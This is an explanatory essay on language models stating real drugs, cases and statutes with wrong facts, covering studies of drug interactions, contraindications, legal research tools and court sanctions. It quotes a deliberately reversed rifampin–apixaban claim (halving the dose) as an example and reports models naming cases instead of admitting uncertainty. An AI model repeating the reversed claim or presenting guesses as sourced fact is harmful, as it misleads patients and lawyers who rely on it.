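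Apixaban (brand name Eliquis) is a blood thinner that helps to prevent strokes and clots. An enzyme called CYP3A4 breaks it down, and a protein called P-gp pumps it out of cells. The antibiotic rifampin, which is the American name for rifampicin, makes the body produce more of both, so less apixaban stays in the blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the official label, and section 7.2 of the FDA's *ELIQUIS (apixaban) tablets, for oral use* covers this interaction. In short, it amounts to this:

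> Rifampin is a combined P-gp and strong CYP3A4 inducer. It lowers apixaban levels, which raises the risk of stroke, so the combination is best avoided.

Here is the reversed version:

A language model might name two real drugs but reverse their interaction, claiming that rifampin inhibits P-gp and CYP3A4, raises apixaban levels and the risk of bleeding, and therefore requires halving the apixaban dose. Rifampin actually induces both, which lowers apixaban levels and raises the risk of clots and stroke. Apixaban's US label advises against combining the two drugs. Halving the dose would further reduce the patient's protection against clots. The error is easy to miss because the drug names are real and the dose reduction is standard advice for some patients taking combined P-gp and strong CYP3A4 inhibitors.

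Every name and technical term in the reversed version is real and relevant to the subject. The advice is real too, since Section 7.1 of the same label says to halve the usual dose when a patient also takes an inhibitor such as ketoconazole or ritonavir.

| Part of the claim | Official label | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| The two drugs | Rifampin, apixaban | The same |
| The proteins involved | P-gp, CYP3A4 | The same |
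| What rifampin is | Inducer | Inhibitor |
| Level of apixaban | Falls | Rises |
| Main danger | Stroke | Bleeding |
| Advice | Avoid the combination | Halve the dose |

Suppose, for illustration, that rifampin has cut a patient's apixaban level by half. If the doctor then halves the dose, the level falls to about a quarter of what was intended.

One wrong word, "inhibitor", produces all this, and a reader who knows some pharmacology and checks the reasoning will find no contradiction.

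Rifampin affects different anti-clotting drugs in different ways, so the reader cannot rely on a general rule. According to the FDA label *Rifampin Capsules, USP*, it lowers the levels of warfarin and ticagrelor. But clopidogrel works only after the body converts it into an active form, and rifampin speeds up that conversion, which raises the level of the active form and the risk of bleeding. The label also warns that rifampin can cause bleeding by itself, through its effect on clotting factors that depend on vitamin K. Anyone who searches the label for "bleeding" will therefore find true statements that seem to confirm the reversed claim about apixaban, so a support check has to find the passage about the right pair of drugs.

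The apixaban label recommends a lower dose of apixaban with one class of inhibitors but names the antibiotic clarithromycin, a member of that class, as an exception. A model that applied the class rule to clarithromycin would classify the drug correctly but recommend too little apixaban.

### Uses are better documented than dangers

If models have trouble with facts they seldom saw in training, and people write less about a drug's dangers than about its uses, models should do worse on the dangers. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested both parts of this idea in *LABEL*.

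The researchers compared each drug's uses with its *contraindications*, the conditions that make it too dangerous to take. For example, people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, must not take the antibiotic ciprofloxacin because it can make the weakness worse. The researchers took 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a large medical database, and randomly picked three uses and three contraindications of each. They then looked for these facts in the drug's Wikipedia article and in 40 abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research.

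| Text searched | Uses found | Contraindications found | Within-drug odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The last column compares each drug with itself, because famous drugs have longer articles that contain more of everything. The odds of finding a fact are the chance that the text contains it divided by the chance that it doesn't. Since every drug supplies six facts, the pooled ratio simplifies to:

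odds ratio = Σ (uses found × contraindications missing) / Σ (uses missing × contraindications found)

If the text includes two of a drug's three uses and one of its three contraindications, that drug adds 4 to the numerator of the odds ratio (two uses found × two contraindications missing) and 1 to the denominator (one use missing × one contraindication found). The resulting ratio is 2.19, so for the same drug, the odds of finding a use are about twice the odds of finding a contraindication. The gap remained even though half of the PubMed searches were specifically for side effects and contraindications.

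All the percentages are low, partly because the database is very specific. For example, a text that mentioned only "myasthenia gravis" did not count as a match if the database listed "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

The FDA labels contained the database's uses and contraindications about equally often, but only 2.6% of the contraindications appeared in the section headed "Contraindications". The rest of those found were mostly among the warnings and precautions. Four people read a sample of the matching sentences and classed over 80% of the contraindication sentences as warnings or calls for caution, and only about one in ten as formal prohibitions. So "contraindication" has a looser meaning in the database than on a drug label. A model that learned from such a database could falsely claim that a drug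 must never be used when the label only advises caution.

#### What the models knew

Rayeed and colleagues tested whether models have the same gap by giving closed-book questions with five options to five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on drugs' uses rose by 18.3 points from the smallest model to the largest, reaching 49.8%. Accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5.0 points, and no model scored above 27.2%, when guessing would score 20%.

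These models are small, open, and far behind the leading chatbots of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a patient would get from a leading chatbot today. The difference between the results for uses and dangers is more interesting, and it also appeared in small models from two other families.

Rayeed and colleagues conclude that models fail on safety questions because ordinary text lacks the facts, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the reason. On facts that Wikipedia does contain, the largest Qwen model got 84.2% of the uses right but only 40.0% of the contraindications. They suggest that articles put a drug's uses at the top and its warnings in long lists, which could explain the gap. However, only 40 of the 600 contraindications in this test appeared in Wikipedia, so the 40.0% represents 16 correct answers. The developers of these models also don't publish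 their exact training text, so the link between text and accuracy is a correlation.

In a harder version, the wrong options were diseases closely related to the right one, and models could also choose "Not enough information to tell". On contraindications, four models failed in two different ways:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
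| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

Each wrong answer here is a correct-entity error that links a real drug to a real disease. OLMo and Granite are similar in size. OLMo gave more right answers than Granite, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. Granite usually declined to answer, which may well make it the safer of the two for a patient.

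#### What the official label added

The models could use safety facts when given them. Given a passage of ordinary text that named the disease, the three larger models in the table gained 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on uses. Rayeed and colleagues then replaced that text with a passage from the FDA label. On the 135 contraindication questions whose answer was in the label, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8%.

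The label did not contain the answer to the other 211 questions, and accuracy on those fell by 4.9 points. Over all 346 questions, accuracy rose by only about 3 points. Some of the loss may be appropriate, since a model that finds no answer in a passage should decline to give one. Still, a system that consults the label for every safety question will improve accuracy by much less than 15.8 points unless it also checks that the label covers the condition.

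When a passage named only a broad family of diseases, such as "liver disease" for cirrhosis, the models declined to answer less often than when it didn't mention the disease at all. They often wrongly picked a related disease.

### Drugs that share an ending

Models can also attach a fact to the wrong drug because two names look alike. The World Health Organization standardises the endings of many generic drug names to show each drug's class. For instance, ampicillin and other antibiotics related to penicillin have names ending in "-cillin". These endings help doctors, but they also let a model write convincingly about a drug it has learned nothing about.

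Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested ten models on two kinds of invented drug name: those with endings from real drug names, such as "dimicillin", and those with no real part, such as "dimiglimto". The models treated the first kind as real medicines more often, and some even accepted "tablecillin".

To find out how much a model relies on the ending of a *real* drug's name, the researchers replaced parts of the name with nonsense and measured the probability, p, of the answer that fits the real drug. They did this for the full name, for the real ending alone, for the real beginning (the stem) alone, and for neither. Three scores divide up the effect of the full name:

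- ending score = (p_ending − p_neither) / (p_full − p_neither)
- stem score = (p_stem − p_neither) / (p_full − p_neither)
- whole-name score = (p_full − p_ending − p_stem + p_neither) / (p_full − p_neither)

The scores add up to 1. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.9 for the full name, 0.7 for the ending alone, 0.2 for the stem alone and 0.1 for neither. Compared with neither, the full name adds 0.8 and the ending alone adds 0.6, so the ending score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The stem alone adds 0.1, so its score is 0.125, and the whole-name score is the remaining 0.125. This model's answer depends mostly on the ending "-cillin" and little on information specific to the drug.

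Mo and colleagues calculated these scores for 653 real drugs in three small models. When Qwen2.5-7B chose a drug's definition from a list, it relied mainly on the ending for 206 drugs and mainly on the whole name for 157. For another 250, it barely distinguished the real name from nonsense. In OLMo-3-7B, whose training text is public, drugs that appeared less often in that text tended to have higher ending scores on this task, though the correlation was weak.

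Identifying a drug by the ending of its name works well for questions about the drug's class. OLMo chose the right definition for 74% of the drugs it identified by their endings and 76% of those it identified by their whole names. But an ending can't distinguish two drugs that share it, and an ordinary test of drug definitions won't reveal this problem.

The models' explanations didn't reveal this reliance on endings either. The researchers took 70 real drugs that each model recognised by their endings and asked it to explain its choice of definition. OLMo picked the right definition without mentioning the ending 53 times, and mentioned the ending only three times.

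#### How often the facts get mixed up

Mo and colleagues checked 70 answers in which models treated an invented drug as real. In 31% of them, every claim was true of some real drug. Another 47% mixed such claims with made-up ones, and 21% contained nothing the checkers could trace to a real drug. In total, nearly 79% included facts about real drugs. The models often presented the invented name as another name for an existing medicine.

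That figure measures borrowing after a model has accepted a fake drug. The study doesn't measure how often models confuse two real drugs, but it does give examples. OLMo said that antazoline, an antihistamine, works the way naphazoline, a decongestant, does. It also credited seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, with targets, trials and evidence of benefit that belong to other drugs ending in "-ciclib". Someone checking whether antazoline and seliciclib exist would find both, and might also find the borrowed trial by searching for it.

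The ending score for antazoline was 2.27, and any score above 1 means the model responded more strongly to invented names with that ending than to the real name. By contrast, OLMo relied mostly on the whole names of minocycline and zolpidem and described both drugs correctly. Four examples are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that the risk is highest for drugs for which a model has learned only the class.

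### Following a mechanism that someone has reversed

A model that correctly recalls the direction of a drug's effect still has to work out what that means for the patient. Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) tested this step in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* by deliberately reversing links in drug mechanisms.

The test used a database of drug mechanisms, each laid out as a chain of effects leading from a drug to a disease. The antibiotic ceftriaxone, for example, blocks PBP2, a protein that bacteria need to build their cell walls. A model read that in certain patients one link had the opposite effect, so that ceftriaxone increased the activity of PBP2. It then had to choose whether the drug would still work, work partly, not work at all, or could make the disease worse. Either of the last two answers counted as correct.

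OpenAI's o4-mini suggested that patients might need more ceftriaxone to block the protein. But in this scenario the drug activates the protein, so a higher dose would make matters worse. The model had been given the reversed link, but its answer relied on the original one.

The table shows the share of correct answers when a link was reversed, either one that began at the drug itself or one further along the chain. The models answered both from memory and with the normal mechanism given in the prompt.

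| Model | Link at the drug, from memory | Link further along, from memory | Link at the drug, mechanism given | Link further along, mechanism given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 10% | 94% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 63% | 17% | 98% | 61% |
| o4-mini | 71% | 31% | 99% | 89% |
| o3 | 79% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 56% | 100% | 84% |

Because two of the four options counted as correct, random guessing would score 50%. Answering from memory, most of the models scored much lower on links further along the chain. They often answered that the drug would still partly work. Mohan and Karaletsos point out that this was sometimes reasonable, because a drug can have other routes to the disease that the database leaves out. Counting "partly" as correct raises o3's score on these questions from 33% to 85%, though guessing would then score 75%. The researchers place the true accuracy between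 the strict and generous figures.

When given the mechanism, these models usually worked out the consequence of a reversal, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in recalling the steps of the mechanism. All five models are now old, and the study tested how they respond to a reversal in the question but didn't count how often they introduce one themselves.

### What clinical evaluations count

A model that checks a patient's medicines for interactions can miss a real one, invent one between two drugs that don't interact, or describe a real one wrongly, giving the wrong severity, mechanism, direction or advice. An invented interaction is also a correct-entity error, since both drugs exist. Most evaluations count missed and invented interactions but only partly check the descriptions.

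#### Longer lists of medicines

*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 750 cases that pharmacists had checked. In cases with three drugs, the model had to decide which of two candidates interacted with the third. In cases with four to six drugs, it had to find the one interacting pair.

| Model | Three drugs | Four to six drugs |
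|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 84.9% | 80.0% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 81.5% | 68.6% |

Accuracy fell for all three models as the lists grew. A random guess would be right half the time with two candidates, but only 1 time in 6 with a list of four drugs and 1 time in 15 with a list of six, because those lists contain 6 and 15 possible pairs. The models did much better than chance on the longer lists, but they still missed the dangerous pair in 20% to 31% of cases.

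The version with only two drugs came closer to testing for correct-entity errors. The model saw a pair of drugs with a severity rating and had to accept or reject the rating, which was false half the time. Models that could usually pick out an interacting pair struggled most with this task of judging a specific claim about one. When GPT-4o-mini accepted a rating, it was right 65.7% of the time, and MedGemma recognised 38.2% of the correct ratings. Random guessing would score about 50% on either measure.

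#### Alerts in intensive care

*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on the medicines of 101 real patients in a Turkish hospital. The patients took a median of eight drugs each, and a patient taking eight drugs has 28 possible pairs to check. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to report only major interactions and combinations to avoid, then compared its answers with those of the interaction checker in UpToDate, a reference service for doctors.

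ChatGPT-5 raised 726 alerts:

- 349 (48%) were for pairs with no interaction listed in UpToDate.
- 297 (41%) were for interactions with a lower severity rating in UpToDate.
- 80 (11%) were for interactions that UpToDate also rated as major or to be avoided. In 27 of these, the model chose the wrong one of the two ratings.

It also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated as major. Some of the 349 unlisted alerts may be real interactions that UpToDate lacks, so 349 is an upper limit on the number invented. Ceylan and colleagues treat UpToDate as a comparison, not as the final truth. But if nearly nine alerts in ten are absent from the checker or overrated, doctors may learn to ignore even the important ones.

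The paper's headline sensitivity and specificity describe how well the model distinguished major interactions from combinations to avoid in each patient, not how well it detected interactions. The per-patient figures also conflict. UpToDate reportedly found no interactions in the typical patient, but 84 of the 101 patients had at least one serious interaction. The alert counts are more consistent with one another, so they are better evidence.

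#### Choosing a safe drug

For *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated 2,443 simulated consultations with hidden medication risks. They asked models to choose among an irrelevant drug, a drug that would treat the complaint but was dangerous for the patient, and a safe alternative. The best of eight models, DeepSeek-R1, chose the safe drug in 59.3% of cases with a contraindication and 38.1% of cases with a drug interaction.

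The average score on interactions was 28.2%, below the 33% that guessing would give. A model that responds to the complaint but doesn't account for the other medicine will tend to choose the dangerous option, which could explain a score below chance. However, Zhao and colleagues counted an alternative as safe when their database did not list the risk for it, so some of the "safe" answers may not actually be safe. The models are also several generations old.

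#### Wrong advice about real HIV drugs

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, looked at complete answers. In March 2026 they put 55 real questions about HIV medicines, in Chinese, to the free versions of five chatbots with web access. Two pharmacists scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. In three published examples, ChatGPT-5.2 named the right drug and got the instructions wrong or left part of them out:

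| Question | Reference answer | ChatGPT's answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long to leave between rilpivirine and an antacid | 4 hours | 2 hours | Wrong value |
| Whether to take ainuovirine with food | On an empty stomach, since food raises the drug's level | With or without food | Dropped condition |
| What to do after missing a dose of Biktarvy | Take it within 18 hours, otherwise skip it | Take it as soon as possible | Dropped condition |

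According to Lima Memorial's *Rilpivirine (By mouth)*, an American hospital's notes for patients, people should take antacids at least 2 hours before rilpivirine or at least 4 hours after it. A 2-hour gap is therefore enough only if the antacid comes first. An answer of "2 hours" that doesn't specify the order can lead to treatment failure, because antacids reduce the absorption of rilpivirine, an HIV drug. The study's reference answer of "4 hours" is safe in either order, but it also leaves out the condition. Experts who write answer keys can simplify facts too, and a grader who relies on the key will not notice.

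The pharmacists gave the five chatbots an average of 4.53 out of 5 for clarity and 3.95 for accuracy. ChatGPT scored 3.91 and 2.78. Only Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, scored higher for accuracy than for clarity. Huang and colleagues asked each question once and tested free versions in one language, so their ranking may not hold elsewhere. But the gap between clarity and accuracy is what one would expect if models write equally well whether or not their claims are correct.

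#### Nobody counts the reversals

Ordak, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to grading the description of an interaction separately. They gave four chatbots 20 patient histories from published reports and asked separate questions about which drugs had interacted, how to treat the patient and what the mechanism was.

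In one case, an eight-year-old boy's face flushed after he received the antibiotic ceftriaxone, which interacted with the alcohol in a liquid steroid he had taken about two and a half hours earlier. ChatGPT-3.5 attributed the symptoms mainly to pneumonia and suggested a ceftriaxone allergy as a second possibility. Like the boy's first doctors, it named a drug that was involved but gave the wrong reason. The experts gave the answer 3 out of 10. A score like that reflects a bad explanation but doesn't show whether it was reversed, incomplete or about something else.

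None of these studies measures reversals directly, and some would score a reversed claim as correct. For example, a test that compared only the drugs and the severity would accept a model's answer that rifampin and apixaban have a major interaction "because rifampin raises the level of apixaban". The intensive-care study saved the model's pharmacological reasoning along with its alerts, but its published comparison covers only whether an interaction was listed and how severe it was.

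Drug labels already contain the answers needed to test models directly. The rifampin label has a long table of other medicines that gives the direction of the effect for each, and the apixaban label covers both inducers and inhibitors. Researchers could ask models about those pairs and separately grade their answers on whether the drugs interact, whether the drug level rises or falls, and what the patient should do.

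## Real cases and statutes cited for what they do not say

A language model can cite a real case or statute that doesn't support the statement it is cited for. Models write citations as fluently as they write everything else, so these errors can be hard to catch even though lawyers cite a source for almost every statement of law and the source is usually public.

### What a citation promises

A lawyer who cites a case or statute makes three promises: that it exists, that the reader will find it at the place given, and that it supports the sentence. Here is an example that keeps all three:

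> A person can sue the United States over an assault by a federal law enforcement officer. 28 U.S.C. § 2680(h).

The citation refers to section 2680, paragraph (h), of title 28 of the United States Code, the collection of federal statutes. Section 2680 lists claims that people cannot bring against the government. Paragraph (h) includes assault in that list, except for assaults by law enforcement officers.

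Suppose a model stated the same rule but cited § 2680(b). The rule is still true and paragraph (b) exists, but that paragraph is about letters lost in the post. Someone who checked only that the citation exists would miss the mistake, while anyone who opened the statute would notice it at once.

A false rule with the right section number is harder to notice. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI research tools sold to lawyers. One tool cited paragraph (h) correctly but added that the exception applies only while the officer is searching, seizing evidence or making an arrest. The Supreme Court rejected that limit in 2013. Paragraph (h) does mention searches, seizures and arrests, but only to define which officers the exception covers. A reader who checks it has to notice that the words describe an officer's powers, not what the officer was doing at the time.

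A citation can also mislead by leaving out a subsection. Another tool wrote that a federal appeals court had recognised 18 U.S.C. § 3583 as unconstitutional. That section lets judges supervise people after they leave prison. The appeals court had rejected the argument. It had discussed an earlier Supreme Court decision against one use of a single subsection, § 3583(k). Omitting the "(k)" made a narrow ruling look like a ruling against the whole system of supervision.

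In the case citation "*Robers v. United States*, 572 U.S. 639, 642 (2014)", the decision starts on page 639 of volume 572 of the Supreme Court's official reports, and the relevant passage is on page 642. Lawyers call the second page number a pinpoint.

A correct reading of a real case may still be useless if a later court has overruled the case. One tool described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it.

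### Research tools that link to real cases

The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested use retrieval, which means they search a legal database and give the results to a language model to write the answer. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues found this true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, in every answer would meet that standard, even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

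When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, the legal research tool Lexis+ AI returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. The search had probably matched the plaintiff's name, Luther. The link worked, so a lawyer who only clicked on it would have found a real case.

To capture such failures, Magesh and colleagues graded each answer in two steps. They first asked whether it was correct. If it was, they asked whether the cited source supported it. These are their examples for a question about same-sex marriage:

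| Answer | Source cited | Label | Counts as a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Constitution protects the right | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided this | Grounded | No |
| The Constitution protects the right | *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Misgrounded | Yes |
| The Constitution protects the right | None | Ungrounded | No, but incomplete |
| There is no such right | Any or none | Incorrect | Yes |

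A *misgrounded* answer makes a true claim and cites a real source that doesn't support it. If the claim is false, the answer counts as incorrect, even if the mistake came from misreading a real case. The headline rates combine incorrect and misgrounded answers, so they don't show how common misgrounded answers are.

The researchers registered their 202 questions with an outside body before the test, so they couldn't pick questions to suit the result. They ran the test between March and May 2024.

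| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 1 in 6 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | About 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working closed-book. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it often failed to give a full answer. It produced nearly as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false claim was enough to fail an answer.

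#### How a tool gets a holding backwards

Several of the published errors reverse a case's *holding*, which is what the court decided. In *Robers*, a man had obtained mortgages by fraud, and the banks had taken the houses. The Supreme Court decided that getting a house back did not count as getting back part of the money, but Westlaw's tool wrote that the Court had decided it did.

Judgments make this mistake easy. Before giving its own decision, a court usually sets out what each side argued and what the lower court ruled. A single document can therefore contain several confident statements of law that the court went on to reject. In these examples, all from Westlaw's tool, the claim came from someone other than the court:

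| Case | What the tool wrote | Whose position it was | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chizmar v. Mackie* | Patients should not recover for purely emotional harm from a misdiagnosis | The trial court's | Reversed it |
| *Doo v. Packwood* | A ban on running a grocery store in a building was potentially unenforceable | The trial court's | Reversed it |
| *Bragg v. Linden Research* | The court recognised players' full rights in what they made in the game Second Life | The defendant company's | Took no such position |
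| *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* | § 3583 is unconstitutional | The defendant's | Rejected it |

The *Bragg* opinion contains the words "full intellectual property protection" in a passage about what the company had announced. A lawyer who searched the opinion for that phrase would find it and might read no further. Searching the rifampin label for "bleeding" can mislead in the same way.

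Lexis+ AI said that a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land was in force, and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision in which Missouri's Supreme Court struck the law down. The opinion describes the law before rejecting it.

The right answer can also change. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that a person under a domestic violence restraining order could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. But the article it cited reported that the appeals court there had found the ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so the tool's answer would now be broadly right, but the article as it then stood would still not support it.

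#### Why retrieval did not prevent it

Each tool displays the documents it found, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answer and look for the likely cause of each hallucination. Some hallucinations had more than one likely cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
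| The source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly or misread the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would help Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often retrieved a relevant case but misread it, so giving it more documents would help less.

Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on some point. Its AI tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed flagged citations after the model had written the sentence. If so, this safeguard made the error harder to catch, because it left the reader with a false rule and no source to check it against.

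These rates apply to products from early 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool shortly after the test. The researchers also chose hard questions, such as those about overturned cases and points on which courts disagree, so the rates are not an estimate for everyday use. Grading required some judgement. A second grader, who independently graded 48 of the answers, agreed with the first on 85% of them.

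### Citing cases from memory

When a lawyer asks an ordinary chatbot for supporting cases with web search off, the model can only draw on what it recalls. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) measures how good that recall is, using questions a lawyer might ask about each of 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade. In one task, the model must list the cases the court cited. In another, it sees part of the list and must supply the rest.

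The score combines *precision* (the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list) and *recall* (the share of the court's list that the model gives):

score = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the court cited ten cases and the model names five, one of them correctly, precision is 0.2, recall is 0.1, and the score is about 13. None of the 21 models reached an average of 7 on either task. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 and 6.4. SaulLM-54B, which had extra training on legal text, scored about 4 on both. The newest of these models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

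The scores may understate the models' accuracy. Courts choose from many suitable precedents, so a model could name a real and relevant case and get no credit. Volume and page numbers also had to match, so the answer "231 Ariz. 150" counts as wrong if the court cited "231 Ariz. 145", five pages earlier in the same volume. All the tasks concern cases, so the scores don't cover section numbers in statutes.

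#### What the models did when they failed

Chen and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model that couldn't recall the right cases would admit it. They defined a misleading-answer rate:

misleading-answer rate = low-scoring answers that name a case / all low-scoring answers

The rate is the share of a model's low-scoring answers, those with a score of 40 or less, that name a case instead of declining to. It was between 94% and nearly 100% for 20 of the models, and lowest for GPT-5-mini, at 89%. These figures also cover a task in which models identify a case from an anonymous description.

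It would be wrong to read this as "models invent cases 94% of the time". The rate leaves out all the better answers, and it puts invented cases together with real ones that the court didn't happen to cite. The instructions also told the models to act as legal research experts and list the citations directly, which discourages an honest "I don't know". (The models did much better at judging a citation that someone else had supplied, a task that belongs with the methods for checking claims.)

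Chen and colleagues then tested a different instruction, which told three open models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation and to explain the legal issue without inventing cases. Each model answered about 9,800 questions with and without the instruction.

| Model | Misleading-answer rate, ordinary prompt | Misleading-answer rate, told not to guess | Declined when told not to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
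| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

For each model, the last two columns add up to 100%. The models either declined or named a case as before, and the share of correct answers stayed near zero. The instruction not to guess is still useful, since a lawyer is better off with no citation than with a wrong one. But even the most responsive of the three models still named a case in most of its failures. Users who give this instruction may also trust the remaining citations more, although nothing in this test suggests that they should.

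### What reaches the courts

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI. It held 1,455 decisions from around the world on 17 May 2026. By 4 June it had 1,545, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 American decisions in it at the start of June. About 60% of those involved people representing themselves, and the rest involved lawyers.

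Charlotin sorts the errors into four main categories:

| Category | What is wrong | Is the source real? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The case or document does not exist | No |
| False quotes | The quoted words are not in the source | Yes |
| Misrepresented | The source does not support the claim made about it | Yes |
| Outdated advice | The source is no longer good law, for example because a court has overturned it | Yes |

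The last three are correct-entity errors. A second label gives the kind of source, such as case law, a "legal norm" (a statute or rule) or an exhibit.

The best-known entry in Charlotin's database is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023. Two lawyers had used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and their filing cited decisions that did not exist. When challenged, the lawyers stood by the citations and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. The entry lists seven misrepresented cases and one false quotation, in addition to the ten fabricated cases for which *Mata* is remembered.

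*Mata* also showed that checking whether a case exists can fail if the database includes fake ones. The judge attached one of the fake opinions to his decision as a warning. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both copied the fake opinion's text into their systems, with links, and took a few days to remove it.

#### Why the database cannot show how common each error is

An earlier version of the database from Charlotin listed 50 decisions dated between 9 and 23 January 2026. A count of their labels gives the following, with many decisions in more than one row:

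| Label | Decisions, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated | 47 |
| Misrepresented | 17 |
| False quotes | 10 |
| Outdated advice | 2 |

Only one of the 50 had a misrepresented statute or rule.

On these figures, invented sources look nearly three times as common as misrepresented ones. But the database includes only errors that someone noticed and a court then wrote about. An invented case is easy to notice, because a search for it finds nothing. The ratio in the database depends on how often people catch each kind of error:

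recorded ratio = true ratio × (share of misrepresentations caught / share of inventions caught)

Suppose lawyers misrepresent 300 real cases and cite 100 invented ones, and courts or opponents catch 10% of the misrepresentations and 80% of the inventions. The database would then show 30 misrepresentations and 80 inventions. Misrepresentation would be three times as common as invention but look much rarer. Nobody knows what share of each is caught, so nobody can work out the real ratio from the database.

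The January entries suggest that the difference in detection is large. Of the 50 decisions, 17 involved misrepresentation, but none involved it alone. Sixteen of those also involved a fabricated source, and the other involved false quotations. The invented case or quotation may have raised suspicion and led people to read the other sources more carefully. A less likely explanation is that AI-written filings nearly always contain both kinds of error.

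The need to link the error to AI adds to the bias. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before chatbots existed, and a judge who finds that a filing overstates a real case may blame carelessness or aggressive argument. A case that doesn't exist is itself evidence that a machine wrote the filing. Most of the January entries list the AI tool only as "implied".

The database entry for *Mendez v. City of Topeka* lists a single fabricated case. Charlotin's own reference-checking software also flagged several misrepresentations in the filing, but the entry's list of errors omits them.

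### Who notices

Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025), a law firm's summary of the April 2025 Delaware decision in *An v. Archblock*, describes a motion with many citations that did not support its claims and some quotations that seemed to be invented. The court noticed, searched Westlaw, and confirmed that the quoted words did not appear in any state or federal case there. A database search can check a quotation in seconds, but it can't show whether a real case supports a claim written in someone's own words.

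Lawyers don't always read the cases cited against them, even though they have a strong reason to. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over an appeal. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were false, though most of the cases were real. The other side's lawyers did not alert the court, and seem to have learned of the problem only when the judges raised it. Partly for that reason, the court declined to award them their costs.

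#### A correction that kept the false claims

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, the opposing lawyers did notice. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, set out what happened:

- *22 January 2026.* The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief that they had revised with an AI tool.
- *27 January.* The defendants' lawyers pointed out invented citations, false quotations and false statements of law in it.
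- *28 January.* The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted using AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected brief. They had taken the quotation marks off the false statements but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court again, listing the errors that remained.
- *29 January.* The plaintiffs' lawyers complained that their opponents should have raised the matter with them first. They insisted that the cited authorities "are real" and supported their arguments.

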